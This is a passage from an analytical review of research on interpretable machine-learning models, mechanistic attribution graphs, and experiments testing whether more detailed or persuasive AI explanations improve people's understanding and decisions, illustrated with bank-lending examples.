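Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on structured data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an interpretable method, had the highest average AUC, 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, black-box methods that combine many decision trees, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168.

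The EBM's narrow lead comes from the 16 synthetic datasets, on which it scored 0.9350 against about 0.930 for the black boxes. The averages imply that on the other 24 datasets it scored about 0.908 and LightGBM about 0.909. This still supports Rudin, since a difference of 0.001 would rarely justify using a model that people can't interpret.

It is less certain that people can read an EBM. An EBM adds up a separate curve for each input and usually some surfaces that show the joint effects of pairs of inputs. Users can plot every part, so researchers often call these models "glass boxes". But Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. If a surface for income and debt had dozens of small peaks, a loan officer could see exactly what the model did but couldn't tell whether it made sense.

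Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a simple hill shape. On six benchmarks, its accuracy was comparable to that of standard additive models and approached that of models with unrestricted surfaces. The more compact models in the 40-dataset comparison lost accuracy more clearly. The two that the paper introduced scored between 0.6 and 1.4 points lower than the leading methods on a 100-point scale. With a 1.4-point gap, a bank would wrongly rank about 14 more pairs of good and bad borrowers in every 1,000. So accuracy and readability can still conflict, but the choice may be between a large interpretable model and a small one.

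Results also vary between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. These are its results for four datasets, under the paper's abbreviations:

| Model | CR | CH | GE | CO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 0.701 | 0.601 | 0.224 | 0.476 |
| Decision tree (interpretable) | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.448 | 0.844 |
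| XNNTab, the paper's own method (interpretable) | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.634 | 0.878 |
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.716 | 0.750 | 0.638 | 0.942 |

On CR, a simple weighted formula comes within 0.015 of the black box. On CO, the formula performs badly, and even the best interpretable model is 0.064 behind the black box. On GE, XNNTab nearly matches XGBoost, but a bank that tried only logistic regression on similar data might conclude that it needed a black box. However, the paper uses its own definition of interpretable, and these scores don't measure whether people understand the models.

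It is hard to know in advance which interpretable method will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually did best at predicting numbers. For sorting cases into two categories, such as borrowers who will and won't repay, the study found no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would do best. Methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

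These results make Rudin's advice a sensible default for a bank. The bank should try several interpretable models, measure how much worse they perform than the best black box on its own customers, and use a black box only if the difference justifies giving up an interpretable model.

The case for simple models is much weaker for images and text, and no one has built a model as simple as a scorecard that can hold a conversation. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), deep neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, while additive models stay competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she argues that designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

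### Choosing what to show inside a language model

Researchers who study language models therefore have to choose how much of a model's computation to show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, faced this choice in *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model took to produce the next word after one prompt. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a simplified graph would run from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin".

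The individual units of a language model rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It uses "features", which are inactive most of the time and often correspond to a recognisable concept. In tests on a small research model, the substitute chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. To make each graph of the model's computation add up to the original output, the researchers added "error nodes", which represent what the features didn't reproduce. The graphs also take as given which parts of the prompt the model attended to, so they don't explain that part of the computation.

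The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output. Their default settings typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. They also score how much of each graph consists of unexplained error:

- The **completeness score** is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or words in the prompt instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
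- The **replacement score** is the share of the paths from the prompt to the output, weighted by strength, that run entirely through features.

Suppose a feature supplies 80% of the input to the model's answer, and an error node supplies the rest. Words in the prompt likewise supply 80% of that feature's own input, and another error node supplies the rest. The completeness score is 0.80, because 80% of the input is explained at each step. The replacement score is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), because it counts only paths that avoid error nodes at both steps.

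Neither score measures completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, since a graph can account for most of a computation without helping anyone predict the model's answer to another prompt. The researchers instead test their interpretation of a graph by changing features inside the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step. But they report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

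## Whether fuller explanations give people better understanding

A fuller attribution graph would show more of a language model's mechanisms, but that helps only readers who can understand it. If people expect just one or two selected causes, as Miller claims, extra detail might not help them. Experimenters have tested this since at least 2013 by giving people more or less detailed explanations of the same system. Their results depend heavily on what they asked people to do afterwards.

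### The music recommender

In a 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and coverage separately. Each participant named five artists. The recommender found the 15 users of the music site Last.fm, out of 200,000, whose listening overlapped most with those artists, and picked 20 more artists that these users played. Its 100 decision trees then chose up to eight songs.

Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, listened to their playlists with paper explanations beside them. Everyone got a list of the song features the recommender could use, such as tempo and loudness. The rest depended on which of four versions they received at random:

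| Version | People | Reason given for each song | Other parts of the system described | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview of the whole process | Three of the four highest scores |
| Broad but simplified | 4 | A tree with only one feature | Same as the full version | Second-highest average |
| Medium | 5 | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty | Mostly near the bottom |
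| Sound but narrow | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst |

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it, and participants completed a questionnaire at the end. The researchers subtracted each person's incorrect statements from the correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Participants gained credit for saying that the system looked for people with similar tastes, for example, and lost credit for saying that it analysed the singer's voice. Every participant made this kind of mistake at some point, even though the list of features was complete.

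The full version did best overall, although the highest score was only 8.4. The researchers had expected it to overwhelm people and the medium version to strike the best balance. In the questionnaire, only people given the full version correctly described how the system chose songs. The eight people with broad coverage named more of the features the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3).

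Some additions helped more than others. People rarely consulted the overview sheet, but half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other sheet. Only two people mentioned the system's certainty.

The sample of real trees was the sounder explanation, but people who received it spent so much attention on it that they looked at the overview about half as often as those with the simplified tree. They also asked questions or expressed uncertainty about twice as often as everyone else. The broad but simplified version got the best ratings for benefits relative to effort, more than three times as high as the medium and narrow versions. However, it received the three lowest trust ratings in the study. One participant couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanations but energy and other features never did.

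Kulesza and colleagues ranked coverage above soundness because the two versions with the widest coverage produced the best mental models. They advise designers to reduce soundness and keep coverage if users won't make the effort to read a full explanation.

The ranking of coverage above soundness is based on groups of only four people. The full and narrow versions differed only in coverage, and the full and simplified versions differed only in soundness. The full version had the higher average in both comparisons, so soundness also seems to have helped when coverage was wide. Coverage ranked first only because its gap was larger, and one unusually attentive participant could have changed the order.

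The scoring may also have favoured explanations that covered more. The overview described the process that the researchers later asked about, so people who received it had been given more of the answers. And the researchers counted "a single path through a decision tree" as an error, although the medium version showed a single tree, so someone who understood that sheet perfectly could lose points by repeating it. The penalty was fair, because the sheet was false, but low soundness may therefore explain some of the medium group's poor results.

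The study is better evidence against the assumption that detail always overwhelms lay readers, since a few people without technical training learned a good deal from the fullest explanation and thought it worth their time. The advice to give up soundness first is riskier. A false reason for a song recommendation does little harm, but someone who is refused a loan and believes a false reason may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

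### Longer rules and new concepts

Two larger sets of experiments measured the burden that extra detail places on readers. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online. The same group recruited another 900 for a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

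Both teams wrote lists of if-then rules for a fictional AI system that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants in the 2018 study checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Those in the 2019 study also worked out recommendations themselves and said whether a given recommendation would be correct if an input changed. The researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten, the number of new concepts from one to five, and how often the rules repeated the same conditions.

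A new concept was a named combination of conditions. For example, a bank might define a "stable borrower" as someone with three years in one job or a guarantor, and then write the rule "approve stable borrowers with low debt". The alternative is to write the full condition into the approval rule without naming it. The researchers expected people to use the named version faster, but people took much longer with it, possibly because they had to move between lines to find the definition.

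The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly:

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing conditions out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
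| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Only the two rows about concepts were statistically significant in all four columns after correction for the number of tests. People also liked complicated rules less. In 2018, they rated ten-line rules about 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than two-line rules on a ten-point scale.

Complexity had little effect on accuracy. In the 2018 medical experiments, accuracy fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. In the 2019 experiments, no change to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The type of question mattered more. When the researchers varied length, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of working out a recommendation correctly. This is a problem for lenders that tell refused applicants which changes would help, because applicants who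 want to try other changes have to answer what-if questions themselves.

Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, which probably hid some effects on accuracy because people could take longer over a harder rule. The teams also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019. This removed people who were clicking through for the payment, but it must also have removed some who found the rules too hard, and a bank can't exclude customers for that reason.

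These results are consistent with the music study because the tasks were different. The aliens' rules were accurate by design, and a reader with a question about one alien often needed only one of the lines, so the others added search time. Kulesza and colleagues asked people to describe a whole system, and the additional sheets helped them do that.

### Seeing the model and noticing its mistakes

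Participants in the music study and the alien experiments did not have to decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied that decision in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The researchers assigned people at random and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results later.

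The models predicted house prices. All of them behaved identically, but some used few inputs and others used more, and people could see the workings of some models while others remained black boxes. The researchers measured three things:

- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output.
- **Following good advice.** Neither fewer inputs nor visible workings made people more likely to follow the model when doing so would have helped them.
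- **Noticing mistakes.** People who could see the workings were worse at detecting and correcting a sizeable mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may have missed the mistakes because of information overload. The same could happen to a loan officer using a scorecard. If an applicant has no salary but large savings, the officer might check that the points add up and overlook that the scorecard has no entry for savings.

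This weakens one of Rudin's arguments for readable models, that judges could see what a tool leaves out and allow for it. Judges might not notice the omission even when the model is readable. The evidence comes from an experiment in which people estimated house prices, and a judge who used the same tool every week might learn where it fails. Even so, a designer can't assume that someone who can reproduce a model's output will also know when to reject it. Simulatability needs to be tested separately from appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

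### Short explanations that open into longer ones

Layered explanations, which start short and give more detail on request, are an obvious compromise. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure and have used it since the Xerox Star, an early office computer. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) applies it to AI systems and compares it to conversation, in which people explain things when needed. A medical system might show a patient's risk score with a sentence of explanation, then show similar patients' outcomes on request.

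Kulesza and colleagues also suggested layered explanations, so that users could move from why one song was recommended to an overview of the system. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends layered explanations for people who are tired or short of time. It reports that users often read only the first sentence of a long text, and that one expert described existing explanations as 30 plots "slapped down" in front of the user.

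If readers stop after one sentence, the first sentence of the bank's letter matters more than the layers below it. A letter that opened with "income too low" would mislead the refused applicant if she read no further, even if the next layer explained everything.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either a summary or a detailed explanation of the data used to train an AI system, with or without progressive disclosure, which presents information in layers. The detailed explanations increased people's trust and their sense that the system was fair and that they understood it. Participants preferred them even though they required more mental effort. Progressive disclosure didn't effectively reduce that effort, but people felt they learned more with it.

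Layers might still help with long explanations but not with short ones, though accounts of the study disagree about this. Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, claims that layers helped detailed explanations significantly more than summaries and kept mental effort close to the level for summaries. It also says that users preferred summaries. The abstract of the conference paper says that users preferred detail and that layers did not effectively reduce effort. The workshop paper on the same study, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), agrees with the abstract and does not mention layers helping one type of explanation more than the other.

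The conference and workshop papers are the more reliable sources, so designers shouldn't treat the interaction as established. The sample is also small for testing an interaction. If each person saw only one of the four combinations, as the project page says, each group had about eight people.

The preference for detail is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Anik and Bunt measured understanding by asking people to list the system's advantages and disadvantages, then checking the lists for accuracy. In the workshop paper they call this a limited measure, because two people could draw different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also saw people skip parts of the detailed explanations. Someone who does this may become more confident without filling the gaps in their knowledge. Detailed explanations took moderate effort, averaging 3.5 out of 7, so exhaustion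 wasn't the main danger.

A stricter test would remove the explanation and ask people to predict what the system will do, as *Incremental XAI* (2024) did. Participants predicted the outputs of both the simplified explanation and the system. During training, they also saw the percentage difference between the two, so they could learn how much to trust the explanation.

*Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of an AI assistant's recommendations on very small screens, including explanations that the interface adapted. People who received explanations felt that they understood the assistant better than people who received none. This feeling did not differ significantly between unstructured, structured and adaptive explanations. But people were less satisfied with the assistant's recommendations when the structured explanation was shown adaptively than when it was always shown. Hiding detail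 therefore also has drawbacks, at least when the reader doesn't control it.

### Do explanations often fail or backfire?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 position paper that calls for researchers to replace the current framework, argues that explanations often fail in practice. It lists cognitive overload and a gap between explanation and trust among the symptoms of the field's problems. The paper limits this criticism to post-hoc explanations of complex models and treats users' trust as the main purpose of explaining.

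Some of the evidence that many AI explanations are shallow comes from the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who reviewed 34 explainable systems published from 2019 to 2021. He sorted their explanations into seven types, from lists of surface features to interactive systems that adapt to the user. The interactive type helped people most in making sense of an AI system, but designers used it least. The review doesn't show how often shallow explanations leave people worse off than no explanation, and the systems are now at least five years old.

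The experiments on detail support part of the criticism. Seeing a model's workings made it harder for people to notice its mistakes, and most people who used the one-feature tree stopped trusting it. But the house-price result is a problem for the paper's diagnosis. People in that experiment were looking at the model itself, so an unfaithful post-hoc explanation can't have caused them to miss the mistakes. Replacing black boxes with readable models, one of the remedies the paper favours, wouldn't fix this either.

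Recent experiments don't repeat the music study or the house-price experiments exactly, but they test related questions, and their results are mixed:

- *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) had 213 people work on an optimisation task with help from an AI system. Explanations reduced mental demand and effort, and people felt that they performed better. It made no significant difference to the overall load which of three formats they received.
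- *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used loan applications. People who received counterfactual explanations had a poorer understanding of the AI's information than people who received no explanation, and a poorer understanding of the explanations than people who saw feature weights.
- *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested support for breast cancer care with increasingly detailed explanations. It concludes that too much detail, or detail that doesn't match how users think about the task, can add to their mental effort.

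The loan result is a particular problem for people who put the reader's understanding first, because Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend counterfactuals on the grounds that they resemble everyday explanations. But the experiment tested people who were evaluating loan applications, a task closer to the loan officer's than the applicant's. A counterfactual may still be the best advice for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

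So "often" is fair if it means that researchers have found failures in several settings. This doesn't show that explanations generally backfire, since some made tasks easier. The failures also need different remedies because they have different causes, including too much information, a false simplification, and an answer to a question the reader didn't have.

### When a fall in trust is a success

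If an explanation is meant to create trust, any fall in trust counts as a failure. *Beyond Explainable AI* takes its main goal, trust, from the US defence research agency's explainable AI programme, but also says explanations should calibrate trust, or match it to how well the system works. These goals conflict whenever people trust a system too much.

Suppose the bank's model makes the right recommendation for 80 of 100 applications, and a loan officer follows all of them, so she makes 80 correct decisions. She then reads a detailed explanation, learns that the model doesn't use recent salary changes, and overrules it 15 times. If 12 of those 15 recommendations were wrong, she now makes 89 correct decisions while trusting the model less.

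The same loss of trust could also do harm. If only 3 of the 15 recommendations had been wrong, she would have made 71 correct decisions. A questionnaire about trust might give the same result in both cases, so the bank can tell them apart only by checking which recommendations she rejected.

Kulesza and colleagues asked participants whether the explanations were accurate and included everything important. People with the one-feature tree rightly doubted its accuracy, but they also wrongly doubted its coverage, which was as wide as in any other version. The researchers also noticed that people with better mental models were slightly less satisfied with the songs. In a group of 17 this may be chance, but it could also be because people who understand a recommender see more of its faults.

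The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that moderately detailed explanations increased trust when a system's decision had violated people's expectations, but had little effect when the decision matched them. An applicant who expected a loan might therefore find a refusal more acceptable if the letter explained it in moderate detail. The letter should have that effect only if the refusal was correct. Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong decisions, which is a separate problem from understanding too little.

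### Who benefited from more detail

More detail helped most when people had to learn how a whole system worked and had time to do it. Participants in the music study spent up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them questions. They also expected to benefit, because understanding the recommender better could help them correct it. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had no control over a system took little interest in explanations of it. A developer repairing the bank's model has both time and control, but an applicant reading a letter on the way to work may have neither.

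Shorter explanations were usually better for checking a single decision. People answered faster when the rules had fewer lines and no new terms, and they could best predict the house-price model's output when it had few inputs and they could see how it worked. The applicant therefore needs the two or three facts that decide her case, in ordinary words, with the conditions written out where they apply.

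The loan officer has the hardest task, because she has to notice when the model is wrong. In the house-price experiments, showing people all of a model's workings made them worse at this. A short warning about the applicants the model tends to misjudge would probably help her more, but the bank would have to test that warning on applications the model gets wrong.

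## Whether convincing explanations mislead people

Herman predicted that researchers who judge explanations by people's reactions would favour persuasive ones. This matters mainly because persuasive explanations can lead to bad decisions. A regulator might approve a discriminatory model because its explanation looks fair, or a loan officer might follow a wrong recommendation because the reasons sound sensible. Researchers call the loan officer's mistake over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Experiments have produced both kinds of mistake and give some idea of when people avoid them.

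### A bail model that law students wouldn't deploy

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail, the decision whether to release a defendant until trial. The students reviewed 37 facts about defendants and said which a model should and shouldn't use. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past time in jail and past failures to appear in court.

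The researchers used a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the jail and court records. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three simplified descriptions of it, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail and court records appear | Share of the model's predictions matched | Students who would deploy the model |
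|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| A description | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| A description | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| A description | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model. Their written reasons confirmed that they decided mainly by whether the descriptions mentioned race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the descriptions showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway.

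Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough (9.1% is one student in eleven). Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 10% to 70%. The students weren't judges, though, and they answered a single question about a model they would never have to use.

The result is a problem for those in the accuracy-first camp who accept simplified explanations as long as their fidelity is disclosed. The two misleading descriptions had fidelities of 97.3% and 98.2%, so disclosing these figures would have reassured people. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a description can match all of a model's predictions and still mislead people about which facts the model uses, because other facts about a defendant may correlate with race. An auditor who changed only the defendants' race and reran the model could have detected its use of race, which was not apparent from the fidelity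 figures.

The six remaining students could explore several explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The group is too small to prove much, but the result suggests that readers are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask about a model.

### Reasons with no content

Some explanations gain trust without giving any information. In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the researcher said only "because I have to make copies", a reason that applies to anyone using a photocopier.

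Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. Thirty people used a mock-up to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people received no explanations, and ten received empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten received real explanations, which described how the app calculated calories and nutrients and gave the system's certainty.

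| Number of people out of ten who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten people in a group, the difference between 8 and 6 means nothing, but the difference between 2 and 9 is hard to ignore. All the participants had a background in information technology, so they weren't naive about algorithms. Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake, since those who chose it after an empty explanation said they had put the mother's weight loss before her tastes. The stakes were also low. The result on whether people felt they understood is the most damaging, because many studies of explanations rely on the same kind of question. If an empty sentence can make people feel that they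 understand an algorithm, that feeling isn't evidence that an explanation taught them anything.

Larger studies have produced conflicting results on how much convincing explanations mislead people. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose answers they could hardly judge themselves. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust higher than those who saw only the predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that plausible but unfaithful explanations could have the opposite effect. They asked people to judge, with help from an AI system, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave such explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. They may have been harder to sway than participants in the first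 study because most people have opinions about songs.

### Accepting wrong advice along with right advice

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the people. Anything that made people follow it more often would therefore have improved their scores. In one experiment, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy. They reached 74.6% when the AI gave them recommendations with explanations, but the AI alone reached 87.0%, so they would have done better by agreeing with it every time.

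Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the test questions.

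On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's recommendations and confidence, which beat the AI's own 84%. Adding explanations gave 88%, which wasn't significantly different, and explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than automatic ones, so the poor quality of computer-written explanations wasn't the only problem.

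In the beer and law-test tasks, overall accuracy held steady because two changes roughly cancelled out. People who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 70 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 82 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 74 of the right ones and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, which also makes 82. A bank that looked only at the total would miss that she now accepts 12 of the model's mistakes instead of 8.

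The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its recommendation improved people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious, so people learned to rely on the AI less. They could learn this quickly because they found out after every review whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether the people she refuses would have repaid.

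The researchers also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. It always gave the case for the AI's answer, and when the AI's confidence was low, it also gave the case for the alternative. People agreed with uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Even so, when a person had written these explanations, 63% of those doing the law test rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. For the beer reviews, the figures were 70% and 57%. A developer who picked a version by these ratings would have chosen one that didn't significantly improve people's decisions, which is close to what Herman feared.

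### When people catch the mistakes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, rather than the fixed human weakness that results like these can suggest. People weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit of getting the answer right, and accept the recommendation unchecked if checking seems too much trouble.

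For example, suppose that catching a wrong recommendation saves the bank an hour of work and the model is wrong about one application in five. If checks always find the mistake, each one saves 12 minutes on average (0.2 × 60), so the loan officer may reasonably skip a check that takes 20 minutes. An explanation that cut the check to 5 minutes would make it worthwhile, but one that took 20 minutes to work through would not.

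Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right in 80% of cases. Its explanation was a highlighted route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

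On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also improved accuracy. Finding the exit without help was slow in a maze that size, so the route saved people a lot of work. When the researchers wrote the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers paid them 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

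The largest effect came from a version in which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group had only 15 people, and the researchers hadn't registered a prediction, but the result fits the broader pattern that people rarely agree with an AI they can see is wrong.

Real explanations seldom make mistakes as visible as they were in these mazes, where every wrong route broke a rule that everyone knew. If a bank's model rejects an applicant for "income too low", the loan officer can't tell from that explanation whether the model judged the applicant correctly.

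Fok and Weld (2023), two of Bansal's co-authors, generalize from this difference in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They compare a maze to a class of computer science problems whose solutions may take a very long time to find but are quick to check. If the AI searches and the person checks, the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

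Fok and Weld sorted earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed this kind of check. Their list has 29 entries, some of them different tasks from the same paper:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Entries | Did people and AI together beat both the people and the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

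Most of the explanations in the first 24 entries showed which inputs mattered most to the AI. Such an explanation can expose a glaring fault, but people usually can't judge from it whether the answer is right. They feel confirmed when the inputs match their expectations and can often explain away a mismatch. The five successes included mazes, trivia questions and questions answered from Wikipedia, where an explanation can quote the passage that contains the answer.

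The split is remarkably clean, but Fok and Weld proposed it when the experimental results were already known, and they concede that the ability to verify is a matter of degree. A fairer test would have had people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

Fok and Weld also call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to these decisions. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. They limit this claim to people deciding individual cases with an AI's advice, so it is not a full rejection of the accuracy-first view. They accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model or judge how it will perform elsewhere. The law students had to decide whether to deploy a model, so it mattered a great deal whether the model really used race.

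Explanations mostly don't help in lending, because none lets a loan officer verify today that someone will repay over the next five years. She can still verify the facts behind a recommendation. If the explanation includes a particular debt and the source of the record, she can ask for a statement and may discover that the applicant has already paid it off. An explanation that ranked "debt" as the second most important factor would be just as faithful but much less useful.

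### Choosing the explanation that draws the fewest complaints

In the experiments so far, either the explanation was deliberately misleading or the AI was wrong. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) argues that misleading explanations can also spread unintentionally. He uses "empirical turn" to mean a shift towards choosing explanations by testing them on users. Because no definition of interpretability suits every situation, researchers try several explanations and keep the one that scores best for qualities such as trust or satisfaction.

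Complaints cost a bank money, so a bank that tests its letters this way will tend to keep the one that provokes the fewest complaints. If the model discriminates, a letter that reveals the discrimination will provoke more complaints than one that doesn't. The bank will then discard the revealing letter, even if nobody there knows about the discrimination or wants to hide it.

John-Mathews tested part of this argument in June 2020 with 800 people from a consumer panel. He asked them to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500, using details from a real woman's record in a German credit dataset. For half of them, the model took gender into account, and the woman was someone his algorithm had refused but would have accepted as a man. For the other half, the model didn't use gender. Each half was divided into four groups of 100, which received different explanations:

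- no explanation beyond a list of the information the algorithm used
- a points sheet for a simple model, which in the discriminatory version gave men 39 points and women 37
- a chart of SHAP values
- two counterfactuals, which said that the bank would have agreed to a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or to one repaid in less than 12 months

The counterfactuals never mentioned gender, because they covered only things that an applicant could change. These are the results for the discriminatory refusal, with fairness and trust apparently scored from 1 to 5:

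| Explanation | Fairness | Trust | Made a critical comment | Wanted to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.38 | 55% | 58% |
| Points sheet | 3.45 | 3.7 | 51% | 55% |
| SHAP chart | 3.3 | 3.3 | 55% | 66% |
| Counterfactuals | 3.45 | 3.7 | 38% | 37% |

A bank that wanted fewer complaints would choose the counterfactuals, but they were also the worst at revealing the discrimination. People who received them criticised the discriminatory refusal about as often as the other refusal (38% and 39%). People who received the SHAP chart criticised the discriminatory refusal more often than the other (55% and 44%), as did those who received the points sheet (51% and 35%).

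The statistics support the argument only weakly. John-Mathews made twelve comparisons, testing each of the three explanations against no explanation on all four measures. Only the fall in critical comments from 55% to 38% was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.016). If none of the explanations had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. A standard correction for twelve comparisons would require a p-value of about 0.004 or lower.

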